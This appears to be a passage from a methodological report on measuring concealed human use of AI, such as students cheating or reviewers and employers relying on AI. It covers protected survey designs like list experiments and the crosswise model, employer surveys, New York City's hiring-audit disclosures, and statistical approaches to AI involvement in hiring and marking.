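The no-design-effect assumption would fail if, for example, a harmless item read "I used software to check my reviews". Some reviewers would think of a spelling checker if they saw the item alone, but would take it to mean a chatbot next to a statement about AI and stop counting it. Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, offer a partial test. An extra statement can only leave a person's count alone or raise it by one, so the treatment group should never have a larger share of low counts than the control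 group, apart from chance. In a 1991 American survey on racial prejudice, 3.0% of the treatment group answered zero, against about 1.3% of the control group, and the test rejected the assumption. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test often has little power and opposite effects in different people can cancel out.

The no-liars assumption is weakest at the ends of the scale. A reviewer for whom all five statements are true would have to answer "five", which reveals that the AI statement is true. If the reviewer answers "four" instead, that is a ceiling effect. A reviewer for whom only the AI statement is true should answer "one", but may answer "zero" if the harmless statements are so rarely true that "one" looks suspicious. That is a floor effect. Both effects lower the estimate.

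If four harmless statements are each true for half of reviewers, one reviewer in 16 agrees with all four. About 1.9% of the treatment group would truthfully answer "five", and if all of them said "four" instead, the estimate would fall only from 30% to 28%. If each harmless statement were true for 90% of reviewers, about 20% of the treatment group would truthfully answer "five". If half of them said "four" instead, the estimate would fall to about 20%.

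### Choosing the harmless items

A list of statements that are nearly always true looks precise because its variance is low, but it leaves people exposed. The 90% list above, which has a standard error of only 4.3 points, has this problem. Judith Droitcour Miller, who introduced the list experiment in her 1984 dissertation, advised mixing common items with rare ones and choosing items that tend to exclude each other, such as "I wrote most of my reviews in the morning" and "I wrote most of my reviews in the evening". Pairs like this reduce the noise and keep most counts away from both ends of the scale.

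If such pairs halved the variance of the harmless count from 1.00 to 0.50, the standard error would fall from 6.6 points to 4.9. Blair and colleagues estimate that following this kind of advice reduces total variance by 40% to 55%. But if the variance fell to zero, with every reviewer's harmless count exactly two, an answer of "three" would reveal AI use as surely as a direct "yes".

Blair and Imai recommend unambiguous items on which people have firm answers, since those answers are the least likely to shift when the sensitive item appears beside them. They also recommend a pilot study to check how often people reach the top or bottom of the scale. In the double version, people with a high count on one list should tend to have a high count on the other, so that taking the difference within each person removes some of the noise.

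### When the noisier question is more accurate

The mean squared error is the variance, which measures chance error, plus the square of the bias, which here comes from lying. Its square root is a typical size of error. The table shows this square root in percentage points for 1,000 people and a true share of 30%, assuming that everybody is truthful under the protected designs and that non-users never claim to have used AI.

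| AI users who deny it when asked directly | Direct question | Warner's design (t = 70%) | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 6.2 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 3.9 | 6.6 |

Warner's design has a lower mean squared error than a direct question once about 12% of AI users would deny using AI, and the list experiment does once about 22% would. For a true share of 50% and typical items, *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* puts the list experiment's break-even point at a direct-question bias of 5.6 points with 1,000 people and 3.9 points with 2,000. The break-even point falls because a larger sample reduces variance but not bias. Warner had made the same point with an example in which 60% of people belong to the sensitive group and a tenth of them deny it. If the randomizing device selects the sensitive statement 60% of the time,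 his design has 1.62 times the mean squared error of a direct question with 1,000 people and 0.84 times with 2,000.

A protected design can be worth using even if some respondents still answer falsely. If 20% of AI users would lie in reply to a direct question and 10% would still answer as if they had not used AI in Warner's design, the typical error is 4.9 percentage points with Warner's design and 6.2 with the direct question. This advantage can vanish if the design also confuses people, so the choice depends on evidence about how people respond to each method.

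Organisers rarely know beforehand how many people would lie, but they can ask one random group directly and another with protection, then compare the results. *When to Protect* combines crosswise and direct answers in one framework, which tests whether protection was necessary and still produces an estimate. The comparison also needs a large sample. With 1,000 people asked each way, using Warner's design at 70%, the difference has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so a gap under eight points could easily be due to chance.

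The table below compares the designs for a true share of 30%, using the settings in the examples above. The last column is the total number of people needed for a standard error of two percentage points.

| Design | What the respondent does | Main assumptions | Standard error, 1,000 people | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Says whether they used AI | Nobody lies | 1.4 points | 525 |
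| Warner | Answers "I used AI" or its opposite, as chance dictates | People follow the instructions, including when the answer looks bad | 3.9 points | 3,800 |
| Unrelated question | Answers the AI question or a harmless one | The same, and the organisers know how common the harmless trait is | 2.2 points | 1,200 |
| Forced response | Rolls a die, then tells the truth or gives a set answer | People say "yes" when the die requires it | 2.3 points | 1,300 |
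| Crosswise | Says whether two answers are the same | People read carefully, and the harmless trait is unrelated to AI use | 3.9 points | 3,800 |
| List experiment | Counts true statements | No design effect, no liars | 6.6 points | 11,000 |
| Double list experiment | Counts true statements on two lists | The same, for both lists | 4.7 points | 5,500 |

With the ICML survey's 1,486 respondents, Warner's design or the crosswise model would estimate the overall share with a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. If half of the respondents had reviewed under each policy, the standard error on the difference between the policies would be about 6.4 points. The organisers could therefore have measured AI use across the conference tolerably well, but could have detected a difference between the policies only if it was large.

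## Judging survey answers about hidden AI use

Researchers have surveyed students and paid survey participants about AI using questions that conceal each person's answer. Nobody seems to have published such a study of employees, reviewers or teachers, and ICML asked its reviewers directly. The method could be used with these groups, since Jerke and colleagues, in *Handle with care*, used both a list experiment and the crosswise model to survey academics. But they warn that both designs take respondents more mental effort and can produce estimates that are too high or too low.

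### Students and cheating

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran a list experiment at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. They randomly divided 1,386 undergraduates into three groups and showed all of them four harmless statements, such as planning to take a summer course. One group also saw "You had cheated in assignments or tests by using the ChatGPT", and another also saw a statement about intending to do so.

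The control group agreed with 1.821 statements on average and the group with the cheating statement agreed with 2.058, so an estimated 23.7% of students had cheated. When the researchers then asked the control group directly, 9.6% admitted to cheating. The students had reason to deny it because the university fails them in the subject for a first offence and can expel them for reoffending.

The 14-point gap has a standard error of seven points, so its 95% interval runs from just above zero to about 28. After Nguyen and Goto adjusted for students' characteristics and differences between schools, the list estimate fell to 20.4%. That leaves a gap of about 11 points, which chance could explain.

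The list method estimated that 21.6% of students intended to cheat, close to the 22.5% who said so when asked directly. Students were more than twice as likely to admit planning to cheat as to admit having cheated, perhaps because students aren't expelled for planning to cheat.

The figures for smaller groups are too noisy to use. Nguyen and Goto estimate that about 33% of women in the later years had cheated, 43 points more than in the earlier years, which implies an impossible estimate of about minus 10% for the earlier years.

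In *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, Newton (2025) adapted the design for UK undergraduates recruited through Prolific in August 2024. The added statement was about using AI tools to cheat on any university assessment in the past 12 months. The list method gave an estimate of 21.9% who had cheated this way (standard error 6.5 points), while 8.9% admitted cheating when asked directly.

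Another 9.4% chose a third answer to the direct question, saying they had used the tools but did not know if it was cheating. The list had no such option, so unsure students had to either count the statement or leave it out. If they all counted it, the gap would shrink from 13 points to under four. Some of the apparent concealment may therefore be doubt about the rules.

Students' descriptions of what they had done support this reading. One student who had a chatbot write an essay plan called this "not cheating", while another who had a chatbot turn research notes into a first draft called that cheating. Yet 85% of the sample agreed that they knew their university's rules.

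A much larger American survey asked a narrower question and got a lower figure. Kapoor, writing for UC Berkeley in 2026, reports that Igor Chirikov and his co-workers used an indirect method to survey more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities in spring 2024. At least 9% of the students who used AI reported cheating with it, compared with 26% of AI users in Newton's list experiment. Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026) objects that the American question covered only submitting AI-generated content as one's own work while knowing this might not be allowed. That leaves out using a chatbot to answer multiple-choice questions, which may be why only 5% of biology students reported cheating. Chirikov calls the figures conservative because students had to recognise that their use was not allowed.

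Reiter, Joerling and colleagues (*Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks*, 2025) used a randomised response technique to study unauthorised AI use in examinations. They surveyed 498 students from three faculties of a large European university. With that sample size, the designs described earlier would give 95% intervals of six to 11 percentage points either side of a true share of 30%.

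Sehgal and colleagues ran the most precise of these studies, a double list experiment. They found little sign of concealment, but they did not ask about cheating.

| Study | Behaviour | Direct question | List experiment | 95% interval for the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Goto | Has cheated with ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7% | 10–37% |
| Nguyen and Goto | Intends to cheat with ChatGPT | 22.5% | 21.6% | 8–35% |
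| Newton | Cheated with AI in the past year | 8.9% | 21.9% | 9–35% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Ever used AI to help with a Prolific study | 11.3% | 14.2% | 10–19% |

The average of the two gaps for past cheating, weighted by their precision, is about 13 points, with an interval from four to 23. Students therefore probably under-report cheating, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### What peers and logs add

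The study of under-reporting that Alex Kale co-wrote asked students about their own AI use and their peers' use. About 60% of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago said they used AI. According to the university, they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Both answers describe the same student body, so they should roughly agree if everyone is truthful and well informed.

The researchers asked 98 undergraduates to explain the gap, and most pointed to shame or the fear of seeming incompetent. One student thought that a visible minority of heavy users led others to assume that everybody used AI. The Hechinger Report notes that students also tend to overestimate how much their peers drink. It describes the 90% differently, as the share of respondents who believed that the average student uses AI. On that wording, the gap would prove very little, because if 60% of students use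 AI, the typical student does, and even 100% of respondents could correctly say so.

Students may not find it very hard to admit using AI in general. Asked directly in *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey of Middlebury College in the United States, over 80% of students said they used it. In Newton's sample, 81% named at least one tool they had used. Students seem to find it more sensitive to admit breaking a rule, or relying on AI for work they think they should do alone.

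Usage logs are better evidence than opinions about peers. In a separate sample, Sehgal and colleagues linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their records of Prolific studies. An AI model classified whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. By this classification, 68.4% of these workers had used ChatGPT for an answer at least once.

About 63% of the workers in the survey sample said they used ChatGPT weekly. If these weekly users behaved like the 408 workers who volunteered their histories, at least 43% of the whole sample had used ChatGPT on a study, three times the list experiment's estimate. The comparison is rough, because the 408 were volunteers and one wrong label from the AI model was enough to count a worker as a user. But even half of 43% would be above the list experiment's interval.

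Some workers may have forgotten using ChatGPT, or not thought of it as help, rather than lied. The 408 workers had each completed about 1,750 studies on average, and ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of them. In 40% of those cases there was a single exchange. In the master's thesis *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) compared survey answers with donated logs and found that self-reports are a workable guide to how much people use ChatGPT. However, surveys easily miss short, one-line or technical exchanges. A protected question can make people more willing to answer, but it does not help them remember.

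### Tests where researchers knew the truth

Nobody seems to have checked protected answers about AI use against what each respondent actually did. The closest test concerns cheating in a dice game. In *More is not always better* (2018), Höglinger and Jann recruited 6,505 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and offered them a $2 bonus for winning the game.

Some participants won a bonus by predicting a die roll. The researchers could not see who lied about their prediction, but they knew that about a sixth should win by chance. If half claimed the bonus, a third of all players must have lied. Other participants had to roll a six on a digital die, so the researchers could see who cheated. They then asked everybody about cheating, either directly or with a forced-response, unrelated-question or crosswise design.

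The forced-response and unrelated-question designs did no better than the direct question. The crosswise model missed fewer cheats but also counted more honest players as cheats, and overall it did no better either. Anonymous workers who had pocketed $2 had less to fear than a student facing expulsion, so there may have been less lying for the designs to prevent than there would be in a university.

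Such failures happen partly because some respondents ignore the instructions. As in the earlier coin example, people who refuse to give a forced "yes" lower the estimate and can push it below zero. If nobody has cheated and a tenth of students say "no" whatever the die shows, the estimate is minus 2.5%. Höglinger and Jann report that most recent online studies of randomised response found either no difference from direct questions or a difference in the wrong direction.

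The crosswise model more often gives estimates that are too high. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, asked 1,685 members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Both are so rare in Germany that the estimates should have been practically zero. When asked directly, none of 548 people reported a donated organ and two of 547 reported Chagas disease. The crosswise estimates were 8% and 5%, respectively.

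In the same survey, the crosswise estimate of excessive drinking was 12 points above the direct one. Earlier researchers would have taken that as a success because they assumed that a higher estimate of something shameful must be more accurate. Höglinger and Diekmann call this the "more is better" assumption, and it holds only if nobody is wrongly counted as doing the shameful thing.

Some validation studies favour the crosswise model, including one in which it recovered a known total that a direct question badly underestimated. But a total can be correct only because errors cancel out. Höglinger and Diekmann also used the crosswise model to ask about a school-leaving qualification, for which they already had each person's answer. It counted 7% of the people it should have left out, but missed enough others that the total was about right.

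### How large the bias usually is

*A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (Schnell and Thomas) compared crosswise and direct estimates for 141 items from 33 publications. The crosswise estimates were 4.88 points higher on average, with an interval from 4.56 to 5.21. This difference is no larger than the false estimates for Chagas disease and donated organs, so careless answers could account for much of it. In *Puzzling Answers to Crosswise Questions*, Walzenbach and Hinz (2023) used a design that can distinguish careless answers from more honest ones. The crosswise model did not verifiably reduce the bias towards socially acceptable answers in any of their five experiments, all in a general population survey.

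The evidence for other designs is mixed. Höglinger and Jann cite a 2005 meta-analysis which concluded that randomised response gave more valid results than direct questions on average, though the results varied widely. It covered mostly face-to-face and paper surveys, and the researchers found only six studies that could check individual answers on sensitive topics. Blair, Coppock and Moor combined earlier list experiments and found that the bias in direct answers was typically under 10 percentage points and close to zero on some topics.

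Compared with that record, gaps of 13 or 14 points for AI cheating are large. The threat of expulsion might explain them, but small studies also produce large gaps by chance. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) adds that protective techniques can fail by confusing people or making a topic seem more sensitive.

### Repairing the designs

Höglinger and Diekmann suggest including a question whose true answer is practically always "no". A survey of reviewers could ask, in the same protected format, whether they had used a chatbot that does not exist. If the estimated share of users were clearly above zero, there would be a problem with the method.

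Researchers can then use the false share to correct the main estimate. If it is 8% and comes entirely from guessing, 16% of people answered at random. A crosswise estimate of 22% for AI use then becomes (0.22 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.16), or about 17%. With 1,000 people and the birthday statement from the previous section, the correction raises the standard error from about 3.9 points to 5.4 if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. The correction also assumes that people guessed equally often on both questions, and Höglinger and Diekmann found that no single cause explained all of their false positives. Other likely causes were people rushing through the instructions and harmless questions that did not produce the expected share of "yes" answers.

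List experiments have a similar weakness. If some students pick a number at random, those in the control group, who see four harmless statements, choose from 0 to 4 and average 2, while those in the treatment group choose from 0 to 5 and average 2.5. The difference of 0.5 makes it look as if half of these students cheated, just as in the crosswise model. About 35% of students would have had to answer at random to turn a true rate of 9.6% into Nguyen and Goto's 23.7%, so carelessness alone is an unlikely explanation.

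Newton's version avoids this bias because it merges the lowest and highest answers for the treatment group into one option, "0 or 7". Random answers then average the same in both groups, so they pull the estimate towards zero. The merged option also guards against ceiling effects.

Attention checks catch some careless respondents before they affect the result. Newton asked participants which of five invented AI tools they had used, and showed them a list of six statements, only one of which was true. In a pilot, many gave "5" as the number of true statements, because the true one was fifth on the list. They had paid attention but misunderstood the task, so Newton rewrote the question and added an example. Sehgal and colleagues made respondents solve a practice count correctly before they could continue. In *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise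 model estimates?*, Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch examined whether people who misunderstand the instructions also cause some of the crosswise model's false positives.

### Reading a higher figure

Suppose 10% of students admit AI use when asked directly and a protected question gives 22%. Each of the four rows below reproduces both figures exactly, ignoring random variation.

| True share | Users who deny it when asked directly | Users whom the protected question counts | Non-users whom it wrongly counts |
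|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% | 13% |
| 16% | 38% | 100% | 7% |
| 22% | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 75% | 55% | 0% |

A good statistical fit does not show that a survey estimate is accurate. *Controlling social desirability bias* reports a survey about campus Islamophobia in which the extended crosswise model fitted the data well and gave a higher estimate than a direct question. The researchers concluded that either greater honesty or false positives could explain the difference, and that they could not tell which from their data.

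A question whose true answer is known to be "no" would help with the first three rows. If 1,000 people answered it in the crosswise format, the estimate would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, which is small enough to detect a false positive rate of 13% but not reliably one of 7%. The question would not detect the problem in the fourth row, where many users still hide or forget their use. Only outside evidence, such as usage logs, could detect that.

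Researchers also need to know which answer people would rather give. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the host suggests that employees may exaggerate their AI use because most employers now want them to use it. Alex Imas, a co-author of the Chicago study, agrees that the setting matters. Where people exaggerate, a good protected question should give a lower figure than a direct one.

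## Estimating AI use in hiring and grading decisions

An employer who turns down an applicant may leave only a status code and a standard letter, and a teacher who marks an essay may leave only a number, so mixture estimators and detectors have nothing to analyze. Surveys can cover these decisions, but employers sometimes answer incorrectly because they misjudge how much their software decides for them. No credible estimate exists for any country of the proportion of job applications that AI rejects or the proportion of marks that it sets.

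### What employers report

The largest official source is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses from the winter of 2025–26 and found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. The questionnaire covers 15 functions, including human resources (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Firms that used AI most often used it for sales and marketing (52%), strategy (45%) and IT (41%). Human resources must rank below these, so at most 41% of AI-using firms, or about 7% of all firms, used AI for any personnel work, which includes payroll and training as well as hiring.

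The 7% is an upper bound only on the use that firms report. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* notes that workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not adopted it, as a recruiter would by pasting CVs into a personal chatbot account. The survey asks about the previous two weeks, so it can also miss AI use at a firm that hires twice a year. Only about 10% of the businesses surveyed responded. A count of firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank that rejects thousands of applicants, and weighting by employment raises the 18% to 32%.

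German surveys cover hiring more directly. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, from the Weizenbaum Institute, reports that 18% of the establishments surveyed in 2025 used AI routinely in human resources and 7% were running pilots. Randstad (2025), a survey of personnel managers by the staffing company and the ifo economic institute, received 538 responses. Among firms that used AI in recruiting, 33% used it to analyse CVs or questionnaires and 31% to pre-select applicants. If every establishment in the 18% used AI for recruiting and the 31% applied to them, about 6% of establishments would pre-select with AI. This is a rough calculation because it combines two samples, and results depend heavily on the sample. The Weizenbaum survey found that 62% of establishments routinely used some form of AI, while IAB (2026), from a German employment research institute, found that just under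 25% used generative AI in the same year.

Other official statistics have no recent separate figure for hiring. Ireland's Central Statistics Office reports seven purposes of AI use for 2025, from administration to logistics, none of which is recruitment. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* shows that the European Union's 2021 survey did ask about recruitment, but those data are too old to be useful here.

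Companies that sell help with CVs publish much higher figures. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reports that 73% of 1,000 American personnel staff said their organisation used AI in hiring decisions. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), apparently about the same survey, adds that 65% said AI rejected applicants before a person looked at them. TechIntelPro's *AI in Hiring* (2025) describes a Resume.org survey in which 57% of companies used AI in hiring and 74% let it reject candidates without human review. The 74% must be a share of the companies that use AI, which is about 42% of all companies.

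That 42% is hard to reconcile with the Census figures, in which firms using AI for any purpose account for only 32% of employment. Part of the gap may arise because the respondents work in hiring, and people who work in hiring are concentrated in larger firms. Respondents may also be counting automatic filters that need no AI, such as a form that rejects everyone without a work permit. The companies also have something to gain from alarming job seekers. Academic surveys would be more neutral, but they are small and go out of date quickly. Rutgers' *Shaping the Future of Recruitment* had 233 responses, collected in spring 2023. Even a random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about six points for a result near 50%.

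### When employers misjudge their own software

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its report *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Most of them thought their tools only supported a human decision, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026).

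Rejections are the hardest part to estimate. ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that software may reject an application that scores below a set threshold before any recruiter reads it. If 10,000 people apply and a recruiter carefully reads the top 200 applications, the recruiter has made 200 decisions and may honestly describe the tool as an aid, but the software has rejected the other 9,800 people. ICO's *Key findings* reports that the tension between saving time and involving a person in each decision was most noticeable when employers rejected people.

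Protected questions do not help with this kind of error, because these employers aren't trying to hide anything. A survey would do better to ask how many rejected applications a person opened. The ICO's evidence can't be used to estimate a percentage either, because the employers volunteered and some of those the ICO first contacted had already given up automated recruitment.

### Counting disclosures in New York City

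New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated employment decision tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. In principle, anyone could count the notices to learn how many employers use such tools.

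In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the public pages of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and the researchers checked the results. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, with 11 employers having both. The two-list capture-recapture formula gives a total of 18 × 13 / 11, or about 21 employers, which is 5% of the sample. This estimate is almost certainly far too low, because both lists include only employers who had decided that the law applied to them, so the overlap gives no information about other employers.

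Employers largely decide whether the law covers their tools. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different obligations, depending on how they describe their procedures. Of 26 firms that answered the researchers' enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

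A missing notice could mean that the employer has no such tool, gives its tool too little weight for the law to apply, sends its notices by email or is ignoring the law. Auditors also told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A cautious employer may also publish an audit the law does not require. One employer posted its audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its software fell outside the law. The 18 reports are a reasonable minimum estimate of the number of employers with some scoring software, but not of the number whose software makes decisions.

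More searching found more reports but did not solve this problem. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking and had found 44 reports by November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The researchers contrast this with an industry report that over 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated scoring. An employer can have this software without letting it reject anybody, so the two figures barely narrow down the share of companies that do let it reject applicants.

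Official checks revealed little about how many employers use AI hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's audit of how the city enforced the law up to June 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same documents and identified at least 17 potential cases. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department that enforces the law, so the number of complaints is no guide to the number of tools in use.

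Disclosure counts are also poor evidence of a trend. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department that has become more aggressive across its work under a new commissioner, with more money and staff. If employers published twice as many audits in 2027, they might be using more AI or be more afraid of fines. The city's register of its own algorithmic tools has the same weakness. City & State (2026) reports that state auditors criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, and that a spokesman pointed to the record number in the latest register.

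### Job advertisements and recruiters' messages

Job advertisements are public, plentiful and long enough for a mixture estimator. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* applies one to LinkedIn postings and finds AI-assisted text. It separately tests the estimator on known mixtures of human and AI text from seven occupational groups, including engineering and sales.

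A job advertisement can show whether AI wrote it, but it is weak evidence of whether AI rejected applicants. In the Randstad survey, 70% of the firms that used AI in recruiting wrote advertisements with it, more than twice the share that used it to pre-select applicants. At least 39% of these firms therefore used AI for writing but not for pre-selection. Up to 30% could have done the reverse, and their advertisements would show no sign of AI use. Analysts also have to remove duplicates, since an employer may post the same text on several sites or reuse last year's. An agency, rather than the employer, may have written the text.

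Recruiters' messages are more closely tied to the decision but harder to collect, because they sit in private inboxes. Applicants could donate them, although people who apply for many jobs would contribute the most. An invitation that mentions an applicant's career is more useful to an analyst than a rejection, which usually lacks such detail. If a company sends the same letter to 9,800 people, the analyst has only one text to judge, and evidence that a chatbot drafted it in 2024 wouldn't show how the company chose its recipients.

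### Marks and the comments beside them

A teacher's written comments are more useful for estimating AI use. A university that has kept its old feedback and essays can use them to build the human and AI reference samples, then run a mixture estimator for each department. The analyst should first remove stock phrases that teachers paste from a list, and should pool very short comments, since either a teacher or an AI could have written "good structure, weak ending".

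The result would be the share of text written by AI, which could be quite different from the share of marks set by AI. Suppose AI wrote the comments on 30 of every 100 essays. If the teachers set every mark themselves, the share of AI-set marks is zero. If they accepted the chatbot's mark on those 30 essays and on another 20 that got no comment, the share is 50%.

A survey can measure how often AI suggests marks and how often it drafts comments by asking teachers separate questions, such as "For how many of the last 20 essays did an AI system suggest a mark before you had chosen one?" and "For how many did it draft comments?" Asking whether teachers have ever used AI for marking would mix the two uses and count teachers rather than essays.

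AI companies can find marking requests in their own records, but a count of conversations is hard to convert into a share of essays marked. If a company finds 10,000 conversations about marking among teachers who together marked a million essays, its system may have processed anything from 1% to 30% of the essays, because each conversation could contain one essay or a whole class of 30. The records also don't show whether teachers kept the suggested marks, or how they used other companies' products.

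None of these sources yet gives a credible figure for AI use in marking. The student surveys described earlier cannot supply one, because they cover a different group of people.

### Timing, uniform scores and sudden breaks

Decisions without text still leave records, and a pattern in the records may point to AI use. Each pattern also has ordinary explanations.

Decision times can show that nobody read a file. Suppose a company receives 10,000 applications and its recruiters have the system open for a total of 40 hours. If reading an application takes at least a minute, they read no more than 2,400, so at least 76% went unread. AI is only one possible reason for this. Many employers begin with yes-or-no questions about qualifications or the right to work, which the ICO treats as fixed rules that involve no evaluation of the candidate. Recruiters may also stop reading once they have enough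 good candidates. In teaching, marks entered seconds apart may come from somebody copying them from paper.

Scores may bunch together if an AI system avoids extremes. Suppose teachers' marks have a standard deviation of 12 points and an AI system's marks have the same average but a standard deviation of 6. If AI sets 40% of the marks, the overall standard deviation falls to about 10. A stricter marking scheme or a meeting at which teachers agree on standards could produce the same fall. Human marks may also bunch together if more students write with the same chatbot, because their essays become more alike.

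Sudden breaks are more convincing, especially when their timing has nothing to do with the decisions. If teachers at a university normally enter 500 marks an hour but enter 440 during a chatbot's outage, perhaps 12% of the marks depended on it. Some teachers would switch to another chatbot, which makes this estimate too low. Others may have chosen a mark themselves and be waiting for help with the comments, which makes it too high. Chance alone would move an hourly count of 500 by about 22 either way, and by more if teachers enter marks in batches, so the analyst needs data from several outages.

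Changes in decisions after a tool is introduced are weaker evidence of its effect than changes when it fails, because employers choose when to introduce it. The ICO found that employers tend to automate recruitment for roles with many applicants. A company that buys software during a surge of applications would reject a larger proportion of people even if the software did nothing. Comparing its rejection rate with that of similar companies that had the same surge but didn't buy the software would help isolate the software's effect.

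Local Law 144 created an unusual opportunity to compare hiring with and without AI tools. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it used these tools widely, but not for jobs based in New York City. Comparing its decisions for jobs inside and outside the city, before and after July 2023, could show what the tools changed, as long as the jobs and applicants are similar.

Changes in measurement can look like changes in behaviour. In November 2025 the Census survey stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a jump in reported AI use at that date could come from the new question. In Britain, however, a jump in automated rejections after 2025 could well be real, since ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) explains that new legislation made it easier for firms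 to decide without human involvement.

### Agreement with an AI system's verdict

An analyst can also give an AI system the same applications or essays and see how often it reaches the decision that the institution reached. People agree with it some of the time anyway, so the calculation needs two reference rates. Suppose the AI verdict matches 80% of decisions known to be human and 95% of decisions known to come from AI. If it matches 86% of the new decisions, then

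π = (0.86 − 0.80) / (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula, with agreement in place of a detector's flag and a false positive rate of 80%. The denominator is only 15 points, so small errors in the reference rates have large effects. If people now agree with the AI verdict 83% of the time, the same 86% gives an estimate of 0.03 / 0.12, or 25%.

| Human decisions that match | AI decisions that match | Implied hidden share |
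|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 40% |
| 83% | 95% | 25% |
| 86% | 95% | 0% |
| 80% | 90% | 60% |
| 83% | 90% | 43% |

A three-point rise in human agreement could happen without anyone changing how they judge. If a recruiter and an AI system each rejected 89% of applicants at random, they would still agree on about 80% of them, because both would reject most applicants. If both rejected 91%, they would agree on about 84%. A slightly more competitive hiring round could therefore move the estimate from 40% to 25%.

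Applicants' behavior can also change how often people agree with an AI system. In the Randstad survey, 6% of firms rejected applications that were obviously made with AI, and another 55% viewed them critically but still checked the content. If an AI system doesn't mark down these applications, people will agree with it less often as more applicants use AI. The 80% agreement rate measured on old applications would then be too high, and the estimate of recruiters' AI use would be too low.

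In the last two rows of the table, the analyst guesses the recruiters' model or instructions badly, so the analyst's AI system matches only 90% of the recruiters' AI decisions.

Sampling error is also large. With 10,000 new decisions, and 500 known human and 500 known AI decisions to set the reference rates, the standard error of the 40% estimate is about eight percentage points. Raising each reference sample to 5,000 decisions reduces it to about 3.3 points.

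Analysts can make the calculation much more robust by choosing files on which people and AI systems tend to differ. They would ask a panel to read a sample without AI, keep the files on which the panel and the AI system disagreed, and only then look up the institution's decisions. Suppose that on these files, other people working unaided match the AI system's verdict 30% of the time and AI decisions match it 90% of the time. If AI made 40% of the institution's decisions, 54% of all its decisions would match the verdict. If the human match rate were actually 33%, the estimated AI share would fall only from 40% to 37%.

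A match between an AI system's suggestion and the final decision does not show who decided. A teacher who sees a suggested mark of 62, reads the essay and settles on 62 may have reached that mark independently or been influenced by the suggestion.

### A study that could supply the figures

For hiring, a regulator or statistical office would have to run the study, because employers won't give outsiders the necessary records. π could be the proportion of applications rejected in one country during a given half-year that an AI system scored or ranked and no person opened.

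1. Draw 200 employers at random, giving those that reject more people a proportionally higher chance of selection.
2. Take 50 rejected applications at random from each, with the software's score, the threshold, and a log of who opened the file and for how long.
3. Inspect the software's settings, to separate AI scoring from fixed rules such as the work-permit question.
4. Ask the recruiters a protected question about chatbots the employer did not supply, since its logs will not show them.

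Rejections by the same employer resemble each other, as sentences in the same review do. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 10,000 applications provide about as much information as 390 independent ones, and an estimated share of 30% would have a standard error of 2.3 points. Taking 100 applications from each employer would barely reduce this error, while recruiting twice as many employers would cut it to about 1.6 points.

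Participation would have to be compulsory, or close to it. If 60% of the sampled employers took part and their share was 30%, the share for all employers could be anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on the share among those that refused.

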